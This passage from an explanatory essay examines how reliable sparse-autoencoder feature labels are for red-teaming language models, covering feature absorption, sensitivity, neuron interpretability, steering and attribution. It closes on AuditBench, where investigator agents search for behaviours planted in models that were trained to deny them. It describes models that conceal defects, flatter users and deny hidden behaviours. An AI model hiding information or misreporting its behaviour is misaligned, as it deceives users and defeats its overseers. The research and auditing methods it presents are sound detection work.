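The author concludes from these scores that either the labels or the tests were "somewhat broken". In hindsight, the author considers the split between the top five passages and the next ten inadequate, because it almost guaranteed that the labels would miss whatever the weaker passages contained. The author adds that some features in later layers may be more about what the model is going to write, which these scores don't measure. The experiment was mainly meant to test a new labelling method, which uses a second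 model's verbal descriptions of the activations instead of the passages. Labels from that method also scored near chance.

EleutherAI's pipeline normally shows the explainer 40 passages, and its labels usually score around 75% or better. The Gemma 3 test used fewer passages, a different model and a very large SAE, so it's unclear which of these differences caused the collapse. The result does suggest that a label based on a handful of top examples may fail even on the next few, which are still among the strongest in the data.

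### Silence from split and absorbed features

So far, the feature has been active on things that its label leaves out. A feature can also be inactive on things that its label covers, and this error is harder to notice. Suppose the red-teamer runs the sixty shop conversations but, to save time, reads only those in which the feature labelled "hiding information from the user" becomes active. It becomes active in none of them, so the red-teamer reads none, even though the model may have hidden the safety defect in twenty.

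One possible reason is feature splitting. As an SAE gets larger, a broad feature such as "math" can split into narrower ones such as "algebra" and "geometry". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an SAE with one feature for words beginning with a capital L and another for words beginning with a small l. Similarly, a larger SAE might have separate features for hiding defects, hiding prices and hiding side effects. A tester who finds only the price feature and treats it as a general detector of hiding will miss the hidden defect. This is fairly easy to fix, because the narrower features can have accurate labels and the tester can search for all of them.

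Feature absorption is worse, because the broad feature still seems to exist but has gaps. Chanin and colleagues found a feature in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B that responds to words beginning with S. It was a good detector overall, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines precision with the share of cases found). But it did not activate on the word "short", although the model can identify that "short" begins with S. A different feature, which responds to variants of "short", activated instead.

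To see which feature carried the information, the team removed the "short" feature while the model was naming the word's first letter, which made the model much less confident in the answer S. Removing everything in the feature except the part that pointed in the "starts with S" direction had no significant effect. The "short" feature had taken over encoding that the word begins with S. Readers can't tell this from its top examples, which just show the word "short".

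This results from the way SAEs learn. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" as the pair of numbers (1, 0) and the meaning of "short" as (0, 1). Since "short" always starts with S, the word produces (1, 1). An SAE could rebuild this with two features, one for each direction, both active at strength 1. In the training objective given earlier, each active feature adds a penalty equal to its activation times the length of its direction, so the total penalty is 2. Alternatively, the SAE could give the second feature the direction (1, 1). That feature can then rebuild "short" by itself while the "starts with S" feature stays inactive, for a penalty of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Both solutions rebuild the word perfectly, but the second, which leaves a gap in the "starts with S" feature, has a lower penalty.

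Chanin and colleagues prove this more generally for a slightly simpler penalty, which ignores the length of the directions. Let $p_{11}$ be the share of text that contains both the broad and the narrow concept, and $p_{10}$ the share that contains only the broad one. If $\delta$ measures the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete, the average penalty is

$$p_{11}(2-\delta)+p_{10}$$

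The penalty falls as absorption increases, while the reconstruction stays perfect, so training tends to produce absorption whenever one concept always comes with another. The team confirmed this with artificial data made from four known concepts. The SAE recovered all four exactly when they appeared independently, but when one appeared only together with another, it absorbed the broader concept into the narrower one.

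They then looked for absorption in hundreds of SAEs trained on real language models and found it in every one. Wider SAEs and those with fewer active features per token had more of it. Their count is probably too low, since it includes only cases in which the broad feature doesn't activate at all and a single other feature has clearly replaced it. They tested only the naming of first letters, which they chose because the right answers are known. They warn that absorption is especially important when a feature must reliably track bias or deception, but they did not measure it for those concepts.

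Deception seems a likely candidate for absorption because it has many narrower forms. If the SAE has a feature for phishing emails, that feature may absorb the "deception" direction, and the general deception feature will then not activate on phishing. A tester watching only the general feature would wrongly conclude that the model does not represent phishing as deceptive. Absorption could also explain why most of the "deception" features did not activate during lies in the party game described earlier, though DeLeeuw and colleagues did not test for it.

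A weak activation can also be a sign of absorption. In one version of the artificial data, the broad feature had an activation of 1.00 when its concept appeared alone, but only 0.22 when the narrower concept was also present, even though the broad concept was just as strong. A tester who ignores weak activations because they are usually noise would discard these cases too.

### Measuring how often a feature stays silent

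Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured these gaps without looking for a particular cause. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on text similar to its activating examples. If a feature seems to respond to harmful requests, a tester can use its sensitivity to estimate what share of them it will catch.

For each feature, the team collected 15 activating passages, the ten strongest and five others. GPT-4.1-mini read these and wrote ten similar ones, and the team counted how many of the new passages activated the feature. They didn't give the model the feature's label, so that a bad label could not be the reason the feature failed to activate. In early trials, including an automatic label had made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the labels were sometimes too general and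 imprecise.

Most features did well. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about a million features, the team examined 1,347 features whose labels had scored at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (about 6%) activated on at most half of the new passages, and 23 (about 2%) on at most a fifth. These figures show that some features with excellent label scores miss most of the text they appear to represent. They do not support the claim that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity, for which Parkhamchuk and Payne cite the study.

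To check whether the new passages were at fault, people compared some of them with the originals without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, close to the 83% for passages that had activated it.

Larger SAEs had lower sensitivity on average, between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million features, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for those with 65,000. Sensitivity also fell with size in all seven types of SAE that the team tested on a smaller scale. A tester who chooses a large SAE for its more specific labels will therefore tend to get features that miss more of the text those labels describe.

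These averages may be too optimistic for red-teaming. To get reliable measurements, the team excluded features that yielded fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens and features that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples. In the million-feature SAE, this removed 79% of the sample. A feature for an unusual kind of manipulation that is recognisable only from a long conversation would probably have been excluded.

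How much a tester can learn from silence depends heavily on sensitivity. Suppose the tester thinks there is a probability $p$ that a conversation contains the behaviour. The feature activates with probability $s$ if it does, and with probability $f$ if it does not. If the feature is silent, the remaining probability is

$$P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{silence})=\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

With $p$ at 20% and $f$ at 5%, the probability drops to about 3% when a feature with a sensitivity of 0.9 does not activate. It drops only to 12% if the sensitivity is 0.5. If the sensitivity is 0.2, the tester learns almost nothing, because the probability is still 17%.

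Testing more conversations helps only if the misses are random. With random misses, a feature with a sensitivity of 0.5 will miss ten cases in a row about once in a thousand times. But absorption causes systematic misses. If a narrower feature for product defects has absorbed the general one, the general feature may fail to activate in all sixty shop conversations, and another sixty on the same topic would only make the tester more confident in the wrong conclusion. Varying the topic, or reading some of the transcripts in which the feature did not activate, would work better.

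### Are neurons polysemantic after all?

Researchers use SAEs in large part because neurons seemed too hard to read. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped produce some of that evidence, including the OpenAI study that used GPT-4 to label neurons.

The best-known case of superposition came from InceptionV1, an older image model in which a car detector appeared to spread out over unrelated dog neurons. Researchers assumed that later neurons recombined these signals to detect cars. Cammarata now reports that no later neurons do this, and knows of no other published circuit that does. InceptionV1's last layer was also full of neurons that nobody could interpret. When Cammarata retrained the model with newer architectural improvements but the same size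 and data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. This change should not have helped if the model had mixed concepts because it lacked room.

For language models, Cammarata gives preliminary figures from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides, or poles, separately. About 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixtures arise as a neuron gradually extends its original job during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", went on to detect "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

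Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed in November with measurements from a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert layers, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons, which a judge model used to predict, with 95% accuracy, whether a neuron would be active in a passage. The model depended more on stronger activations, and the descriptions fitted them better.

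These results suggest that testers could safely ignore many weak activations, at least in neurons. But the 2.9% is an average over ordinary text, and a rare harmful behaviour could depend on weak activations without noticeably changing that average. The 95% comes from a comparison with random text, which is a much easier test than a comparison with hard negatives. The results also do not directly apply to SAE features, whose weak activations may behave differently.

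Part of the disagreement is about what counts as one meaning. Cammarata notes that the 90% depends on how many weak activations one includes and how broadly one defines a job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one job or several. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the model's output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B helps the model produce the name "John", both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs look like a strange mixture of hacking and the Bible, although it has one clear job when judged by its output. Its automatic label describes the inputs and doesn't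 mention John, so even a neuron with a single meaning can have a misleading label.

If Goodfire is right, testers could look at neurons directly and avoid absorption, which arises when the SAE learns its features. Their mistakes would also tend to be smaller, because someone who tests the wrong one of two related meanings is still close to the right topic, unlike someone who confuses spies with chess. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons have already helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in specially trained models.

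Even a small proportion of exceptions could be a lot of neurons. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, so if nobody understands 2% of them, 40,000 poles are unexplained. The number of active neurons is also a problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated Goodfire's test on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needs to keep the increase in error within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. Even if each neuron is easy to understand, a tester will have many more to read in a bigger model.

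The blogger testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises an objection that dates back to BERT. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate what a model will do in untested situations, but researchers can describe a neuron only from the prompts and data they choose. Tigges and colleagues searched ten billion tokens, and their descriptions helped them write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in that collection. They are therefore less likely to have missed a neuron's strongest triggers, but it could still have a second meaning that is rare in web text and common in, say, long conversations with an AI agent.

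### Do larger SAEs fix the problem?

Peng and colleagues defend SAEs on different grounds, against the view of many researchers that SAE features are unstable and that larger SAEs just break concepts into smaller and smaller pieces. If models build their representations from a fixed set of basic concepts, small SAEs should learn the most common ones and larger SAEs should keep them. The team tested this prediction on SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features. About 70% of the feature directions in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a close match in every larger one. SAEs trained on different text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions.

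The theory also predicts that broad features lost through splitting should eventually return. The team tracked a feature for words beginning with "a", and recorded how often it was active on words with particular first letters:

| Features in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

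The smallest SAE had one broad feature that covered nearly everything. In the middle one, narrower features covered most of the words that begin with "ab", "ap" and "as" instead. The largest had room for both the broad feature and the narrow ones. The dip disappeared when the team let the smaller SAEs use as many active features per text as the largest, so the loss may be due less to size than to too strict a limit on the number of active features.

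This seems to conflict with the finding that absorption and low sensitivity get worse in larger SAEs. The limit on activity may explain some of the difference, since Tian and colleagues also found better sensitivity in SAEs with more active features. But their million-feature SAEs had not recovered, despite being much larger than any that Peng and colleagues tested. Peng and colleagues also used only embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers for tasks such as search. They have yet to test the theory on the internal layers of the chat models that red-teamers examine.

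If the theory holds there too, a tester could check a lead by looking for the same feature in a larger SAE, or in one trained on different text. A polysemantic feature like the one for transformers might split into a separate feature for each meaning, and the tester could see which of them is active in the suspicious chat. A feature with no match is a weaker basis for three days of testing. A match suggests that the feature is real, but both labels could still be wrong, particularly if the same explainer wrote them from the same kind of text.

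## Experiments that try to break a label

Changing the text or the model in a way that should expose a wrong label is a harder test than looking for a match in another SAE. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this with features that seemed to track reasoning. They concluded that none of the features they examined closely actually tracked it.

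### Choosing the "reasoning" features

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Earlier studies looked for the features behind this by comparing text that contains such steps with text that doesn't, and picking the features whose activations differed most. Ma and colleagues began the same way. They used two collections of reasoning text, one of hard maths problems with worked solutions and one of general questions with written-out thinking, and compared each with general web text. They took 1,000 passages of up to 64 tokens from each source and recorded every feature's highest activation in each passage.

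They then ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, which compares the difference between two averages with the spread of the data:

$$d=\frac{\bar a^{R}-\bar a^{N}}{s}$$

Here $\bar a^{R}$ is the feature's average on reasoning text, $\bar a^{N}$ is its average on web text, and $s$ is the standard deviation pooled over both. If a feature averages 6 on reasoning text and 4 on web text, and $s$ is 2.5, then $d$ is 0.8. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

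The top 100 features became the candidates. The team repeated this for 22 configurations, each a combination of model, layer, reasoning collection and ranking method. In the 14 main configurations, the candidates' average $d$ was between 0.68 and 1.04. At these values, a feature's activations on the two kinds of text still overlap a good deal. In one set with an average $d$ of 0.83, a random reasoning passage activated a candidate more strongly than a random web passage did only about two-thirds of the time.

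### Inserting the trigger words

A feature that tracks reasoning should not respond to a few stray words. For each candidate, Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which it was most active and inserted some of them into web passages. They tried eight methods, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text, or adding them with the words that usually come before them. They calculated Cohen's $d$ again, between 500 passages with the insertions and 500 without, and kept the largest result for each feature.

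Across the 14 main configurations, 45% to 90% of the candidates responded ($d \geq 0.2$). The paper gives this range for all 22 configurations, but including the other eight widens it to 43% to 96%.

However, a $d$ of 0.2 is a weak response. If only large effects count, the share is between 23% and 66% in the main configurations and between 1% and 8% in the two older Gemma 2 models. So the share of "reasoning features" that are really word detectors depends heavily on the model.

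The size of the response also depends on whether it is measured by the mean or the median. In one configuration, the candidates' mean activation was 417 on plain web text, 550 with the insertions and 558 on reasoning text, so the insertions almost closed the gap. But the medians were 26, 69 and 144, so the insertions closed only about a third of the gap for a typical feature. A few very active features account for most of the mean.

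If a feature fails this test, a tester should not treat its activity in a chat as a sign of reasoning, since the chat may just contain "wait" or "let's". The test shows only that these words are enough to activate the feature, so it may also respond to reasoning.

### Counterexamples and paraphrases

Some candidate features did not respond to inserted words. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of these from each configuration and had Google's Gemini 3 Pro try to discredit them. Gemini received the tokens and passages that most activated each feature and hypothesized what pattern the feature detects. It then wrote non-reasoning text containing the pattern, and paraphrased the reasoning passages to remove the pattern but keep the meaning.

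A non-reasoning text counted as a false positive if it activated the feature at more than half of the feature's highest level on reasoning text. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if it activated the feature at less than 5% of that level. Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped early once it had three successes of each kind.

One feature was most active on passages such as a plan to list a project's challenges and then deal with each in turn. Gemini proposed that the feature detects words like "separately" and "individually" in step-by-step text. The feature activated strongly on instructions for wrapping china plates separately, but barely on a paraphrase of a time calculation.

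Gemini classified none of the 248 features it examined in the main configurations as a genuine reasoning feature, and none of the 117 from three other models. Yet all these models produce step-by-step solutions, and one of them got 27% of a set of competition maths problems right. A failed label is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the labelled behaviour. Dropping a "deception" feature after a test like this removes one reason to suspect deception without giving the tester a new reason to rule it out.

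### Why sparsity favours simple cues

Ma and colleagues also prove a theorem that may explain why this happens. Suppose the model's activations on a reasoning passage have two parts. One is a cue, such as the word "wait", which always has the same direction. The other is everything that varies from one passage to the next, such as the phrasing and the order of the steps, and is spread evenly over many directions. Suppose too that an SAE already has a feature for each of these directions.

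The penalty on activity makes the SAE reduce every activation by a fixed amount and set any activation smaller than that amount to zero. The cue produces one large activation, which shrinks modestly, while the varied part produces many small ones, most of which become zero.

If the varied part has total strength $b$ and is spread over $m$ directions, and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty, the share of its energy (the sum of the squared activations) that survives is on average at most

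$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u},\qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}$$

For example, if both parts have strength 1 and the penalty reduces each activation by 0.25, the cue falls from 1 to 0.75 and keeps 56% of its energy. The varied part keeps about 42% if it is spread over four directions and about 0.2% if it is spread over 100.

Here the SAE loses the richer concept because representing it takes too many small activations. This differs from absorption, in which a narrow feature takes over part of a broader one.

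The theorem describes an idealised SAE whose directions are already in place, so it does not show what training will produce. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that only the cue has a stable direction. If a model represented "this is reasoning" in a single direction, an SAE could keep that direction as easily as the one for the word "wait". Likewise, an SAE could have a good deception feature if the model represents all its lies in one direction, but might have only features for words that often accompany lies if the model represents each kind of lie differently.

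### Are the criteria too strict?

To count as genuine, a feature had to respond reliably to reasoning, ignore vocabulary typical of reasoning when there was no reasoning, and keep responding when only the wording changed. A capable opponent might be able to make any feature fail this test. Gemini had up to 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample and needed only three successes, so a feature that handled 94% of the difficult texts correctly could still fail.

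In practice, failures were much more common than that. Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds for 153 features, and about three-quarters took no more than two. For those features, Gemini therefore wrote at most ten texts of each kind, and at least three of each succeeded.

The counterexamples are more questionable. In one, the writer works out which board is the bottom of a bookshelf by looking for pre-drilled holes, which is arguably simple reasoning. One of the paraphrases explains that patterns such as powers of ten make large multiplications easier. This describes a method without using it, so a good reasoning feature might correctly stay inactive. Gemini both wrote the texts and made the final classifications. Ma and colleagues do not describe running the procedure on a feature with an uncontroversial meaning, such as "coffee". If a good feature of that kind would also have failed,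 the score of zero out of 248 is weaker evidence.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, provide some evidence that a feature can at least partly pass the paraphrase test. They suspected that ordinary SAEs learn surface details because these SAEs have to rebuild each token's activations separately. So they trained SAEs on activations from one of Alibaba's Qwen models, averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. They then removed cues like "wait" from text and tested whether the SAEs could detect backtracking, where a writer abandons one approach and tries another. The best new SAE detected 66% of cases, while the two ordinary kinds detected less than 5%.

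This also supports part of Ma and colleagues' case, since the ordinary SAEs failed badly once the cues were gone. In a random sample of features, Wang and colleagues judged 17% of those from an ordinary SAE to have a stable meaning that no simple surface pattern could explain, compared with 35% from the new kind. So the strict criteria probably explain why the count was exactly zero, but not why so many candidates depended on wording. A tester can relax the criteria to suit the use. A feature that misses a third of cases may be good enough to suggest what to test, but not to show that a behaviour is absent.

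### The same design for a "deception" label

The following illustration is hypothetical. It uses the invented feature from earlier, labelled "hiding information from the user", whose strongest examples come from spy fiction.

The tester first collects the feature's strongest tokens, perhaps "secret", "courier" and "hidden", and puts them in front of an honest answer about a shop's opening hours. If the feature responds, its activity in a real chat may reflect nothing more than vocabulary. If it does not, the tester writes four short scenes in which a shop assistant has a file on a kettle:

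| Product file | Assistant's reply | Should the feature respond? |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions a fire risk | Recommends the kettle and leaves out the risk | Yes |
| Mentions no fault | The same reply, word for word | No |
| Mentions a fire risk | Recommends the kettle but explains the risk | No |
| Mentions no fault | Describes a film in which a spy hides a letter | No |

The top two scenes have identical replies, so the wording of the reply cannot explain a difference between them. The scene in which the assistant explains the risk shows whether the feature is only responding to the fire risk in the file. The tester can then rewrite the deceptive reply in several styles, such as curt, chatty or formal, and see whether the feature stays active.

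If the feature responds only to the spy film, the label is wrong, and the tester can drop the lead unless there is another reason to pursue it. If the feature responds as the label predicts to all four scenes and the rewrites, the label is well supported for this kind of conversation. But the tester wrote the replies, and would still have to collect the model's own replies to find out whether the model conceals anything.

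The scenes need to be closely matched because a looser comparison can pick out features that track some other difference between the texts. Outside the party game, DeLeeuw and colleagues gave Llama models 149 prompts about insider trading. They ranked features by the difference in average activation between cases where the model made the trade and cases where it refused. The top-ranked features had labels such as "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Trade execution code patterns". The team took these as signs of ethical decision-making, but they may instead reflect how much trading detail each group of texts contained.

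### When the highlighted spot is not the trigger

The tokens marked for an explainer are not always what triggered the feature. A model combines information from different parts of its input, so something in one place can activate a feature in another. Han, Kim and Kwak demonstrated this in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) for CLIP, a model that processes an image as a grid of small patches. One feature, which they named "Despair", was most active on a patch of background floor. They traced the activation back through the model and found that it came mainly from spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The feature responded only if the image also contained a frowning face.

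To check the tracing, they started with a blank image and added the original image's patches one at a time. The activation recovered much faster when they followed the tracing's order than when they started with the patches where the feature was most active.

Most features did not have this problem. Han and colleagues checked the first 100 features in each layer. They found mismatches in about 14% of the features in the worst layer and in hardly any in the early layers. They expect something similar in language models but did not test it.

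A deception feature might be most active on the full stop at the end of a reply because of a sentence hundreds of words earlier, in a product file in the prompt. Someone who looked only at the full stop would think the feature detects punctuation. A tester could identify the real trigger by deleting the sentence and checking whether the activation drops. Without this test, they may spend days varying parts of the prompt that make no difference.

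### What a feature does to the output

All these tests concern what activates a feature, but seven labels in the 50-feature audit failed because they missed the words the feature promotes. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) based labels on a feature's effect on the model's output instead. Their least compute-intensive method multiplies a feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to score possible next tokens, which gives a list of the words the feature promotes. Another method sets the feature to a high value on random snippets of text and records which tokens' scores rise or fall most. In both cases, a language model turns the words into a label.

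One feature responds to text about competition in business and finance, but it promotes the word "war". Together, these descriptions suggest that the feature helps the model write phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". A tester who saw only the list of promoted words might waste time checking whether the model tends to write about military violence.

The team tested labels in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote sentences that should or should not activate the feature according to its label, and the team checked them against the feature's actual activations. In the output test, the team amplified the feature while the model continued prompts such as "I think". A judge then used the label to pick out the resulting text from two others, each produced by amplifying a random feature, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Labels based on activating passages usually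 did better on the input test, while labels based on promoted words usually did better on the output test. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence generally did best overall.

They also compared the input and output labels of 100 features by hand. The two were similar for 41% of the features and had no clear relation for 13%. For the rest, either the two labels described different parts of a larger whole or the output label was a more general version of the input label. These labels had passed the tests, so the differences were not simply due to bad labelling.

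Output labels also cover some features that other methods miss. A "dead" feature never activates on the text collection, so it has no passages to label it from, and a tester who searches the labels won't find it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the words that dead features promote to write text that might activate them. This worked, often with a single word, for 62% of those from the model's residual stream (the running list of numbers to which each layer adds) and 9% of those from another part of the model.

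The words a feature promotes can also be misleading. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a feature in Llama that promotes words such as "comedy" and "comedian", and that a language model rated 10 out of 10 for comedy. When the model was steered with this feature, its output drifted towards embarrassment in two of three runs. The list of promoted words is a quick way to form a hypothesis about a feature, but steering is needed to test it.

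### Choosing features by their effect

In an earlier study, OpenAI researchers compared a model before and after harmful training, picked the features whose activations had changed most, and steered with each one. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out that these features need not cause the behaviour, so a team that steers only with them may never test the ones that do. Steering with every feature would take too much compute, since their sparse autoencoders typically have two million features.

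Their alternative, attribution, estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular reply:

$$\delta_i=-(\mathbf g\cdot\mathbf d_i)\,\big((\mathbf a-\bar{\mathbf a})\cdot\mathbf d_i\big)$$

Here $\mathbf a$ is the list of activations at one token of the prompt, $\bar{\mathbf a}$ is the average list over many prompts, and $\mathbf d_i$ is the feature's direction. The gradient $\mathbf g$ measures how small changes in the activations affect the loss, which is lower when the reply is more probable. So $-\mathbf g\cdot\mathbf d_i$ measures how much a small increase in the feature would raise the reply's probability, and the other factor measures how far the feature is above its usual level. The score is high only if the feature is unusually active and affects the reply.

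Suppose one feature is 8 units above its usual level and each unit contributes 0.01, while another is 1 unit above and contributes 0.3. The first ranks higher by activation, but the second has the higher attribution score, 0.3 compared with 0.08.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing focused on a behaviour by taking prompts that sometimes led to a bad reply and sometimes a good one, and calculating the difference in attribution between the two replies. They used 35 pairs of replies from a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on false health information, and 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have. For each model, they compared the top 100 features by attribution with the top 100 by change in activation. More of the attribution features could steer the model towards or away from the bad behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

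The same feature ranked first in both cases. When the team amplified it in models without the faults, misaligned replies increased by 53% and unwarranted endorsements by 40%, more than with any other feature they tried. GPT-5 described the passages that most activate the feature as long political arguments, but the text produced by steering with the feature as provocative and incendiary. A tester with only the first description might have tested for political bias and never connected the feature with bad health advice or flattery.

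The attribution formula assumes that a feature's effect changes linearly, which can be badly wrong for large changes. Attribution also needs replies that already show the behaviour, so it cannot point a tester to a fault that nobody has seen. It is useful for following up a known fault. In this case, a team that had found one of the two problems would have had a reason to test for something like the other.

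### Coffee and coffins

Steering can also show that a label is too generous. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated some of Templeton and colleagues' experiments, using Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and public SAEs. Much of the replication worked. A feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and amplifying it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee.

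Another feature, labelled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". The team suppressed it and gave the model the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. Without steering, the model wrote about a coffin. With the feature suppressed, it used words like "casket", which avoid the spelling but keep the idea of a coffin.

The funeral prompt was a good choice because the label would not have suggested it. If the team had tried only prompts about drinks, suppressing "coff" would presumably have suppressed "coffee", and the label would have seemed right. A tester who takes all the steering prompts from the label is likely to make the same mistake. Tests of a feature labelled "fraud" could usefully include prompts that share only spelling, style or setting with fraud.

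Two other features were also labelled "references to coffee", but they behaved differently from the "coff" feature and from each other. Ronge and colleagues also took five coffee features from one layer and wrote a list of ten terms to suit each label. Only two of the five features responded more strongly to their own list than the other four did. One feature, supposedly about wine and coffee, responded to "cup of poison" but not to the word "coffee" alone. A feature labelled as about climate change was active on almost 97% of all tokens.

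The effect of steering also depended on its strength. At a low setting, a tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and the answer became tennis only when the setting was doubled. A tester who stopped at the lower setting would have rejected a roughly correct label. The study by Ronge and colleagues shows that these errors are easy to find, but it gives examples without rates, so it doesn't measure how common they are.

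Strong steering can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the label. Ma and colleagues amplified three of their "reasoning" features, and one of them reduced accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 38% to 14%. They describe the overall results as minimal changes or declines. A fall of that size could mean that the feature matters for reasoning, or just that strong steering disrupts the model. They did not report the effect of steering random features equally hard, which would have helped to separate these explanations. OpenAI's study did show the typical range for random features.

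*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) searched eight multiple-choice datasets for SAE features that predict when a model will answer wrongly. Many of the features it found were tied to the format, the topic or the arrangement of the options. After these were filtered out, steering with features from the question and answer options shifted the model's preferences more than steering with random active features, which served as the control. But it rarely changed the answer, and the direction of the shift varied with the wording of the prompt and the order of the options.

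A red-teamer could still use such a feature to find questions on which the model is likely to fail, and then test the model on them, because a good lead only has to predict where the fault is. The red-teamer would need the causal evidence to explain the fault, or to claim that suppressing the feature would fix it.

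## AI investigators searching for planted behaviours

The nearest thing to a measurement of the effort diverted by mislabelled features comes from investigator agents, AI systems that question another model and report what they find. Experiments on a feature can show that its label is wrong, but not how much effort the label would divert if someone believed it. Measuring that requires observing many investigations of models whose faults are already known. An AI agent can investigate the same model repeatedly, starting afresh each time, whereas a human tester can do so only once because afterwards they know the answer.

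### How AuditBench works

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some of these, such as flattering the user, show up in many ordinary replies. Others appear only in certain situations. For example, one set of models gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else.

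Each behaviour comes in four versions. The team planted it with either 3,000 chats that show the behaviour or 40,000 invented documents that describe it. Many of the resulting models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the team also trained them to deny it. The lighter training used only examples of good denials, while the heavier training also penalised admissions.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. By default it could only chat with the target and change the target's instructions. Each run lasted until the investigator had written 25,000 tokens, not counting the output of its tools. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run succeeded if a judge model found any of them correct. The team tried 13 set-ups, one with only the default abilities and 12 with an additional tool, and ran each 16 times on every target, for 896 runs per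 set-up.

One of the tools gave the agent SAE labels. The team ran the target on 50 general prompts and took the 50 most active features at each token. Claude Haiku 4.5 discarded labels about grammar and other low-level patterns, then dropped any token whose remaining labels did not seem to share a theme. This probably removed many wrong labels, since a wrong label often looks out of place among the other labels on the same token. But the filter compares labels with each other, not with the text, so it would miss an error that several labels share.

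### What the tools added

The agent with chat alone succeeded in about a third of its runs:

| Set-up | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Plain-text completion, with generated inputs | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with generated inputs | 53.2% |
| Starting the target's reply, with generated inputs | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Summaries of earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

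The top three set-ups are black-box techniques that push the target model out of its usual role. The agent can have the target continue plain text, write the user's side of the conversation, or finish a reply that the agent has started. In these set-ups, a helper model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the same techniques did no better than chat, at about 35%.

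Five tools used the model's internals: SAE labels, two kinds of steering, the logit lens (which shows the words a model seems likely to produce, based on a middle layer) and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). After the lighter denial training, average success on the document-trained models rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with these tools, while on the chat-trained models it stayed at around 34%. After the harder denial training, agents with internal tools did 3.5 points worse than agents with chat alone on the document-trained models and 3.8 points worse on the chat-trained ones. SAE labels and the logit lens gave little benefit in any of the four groups.

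The two drops are weak evidence of harm because each group had only 224 chat-only runs, which gives the comparison rate a margin of error of up to six points. The evidence that the tools stopped helping is clearer. On the chat-trained models with the harder denial training, nine of the 12 tools scored below chat alone, and the best of the other three gained 2.1 points.

Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A tool could do well in their separate tests of whether its output contained good evidence about the planted behaviour, yet not help the agent. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. For example, it never tried plain-text completion without generated inputs in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

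### Two relevant labels with different results

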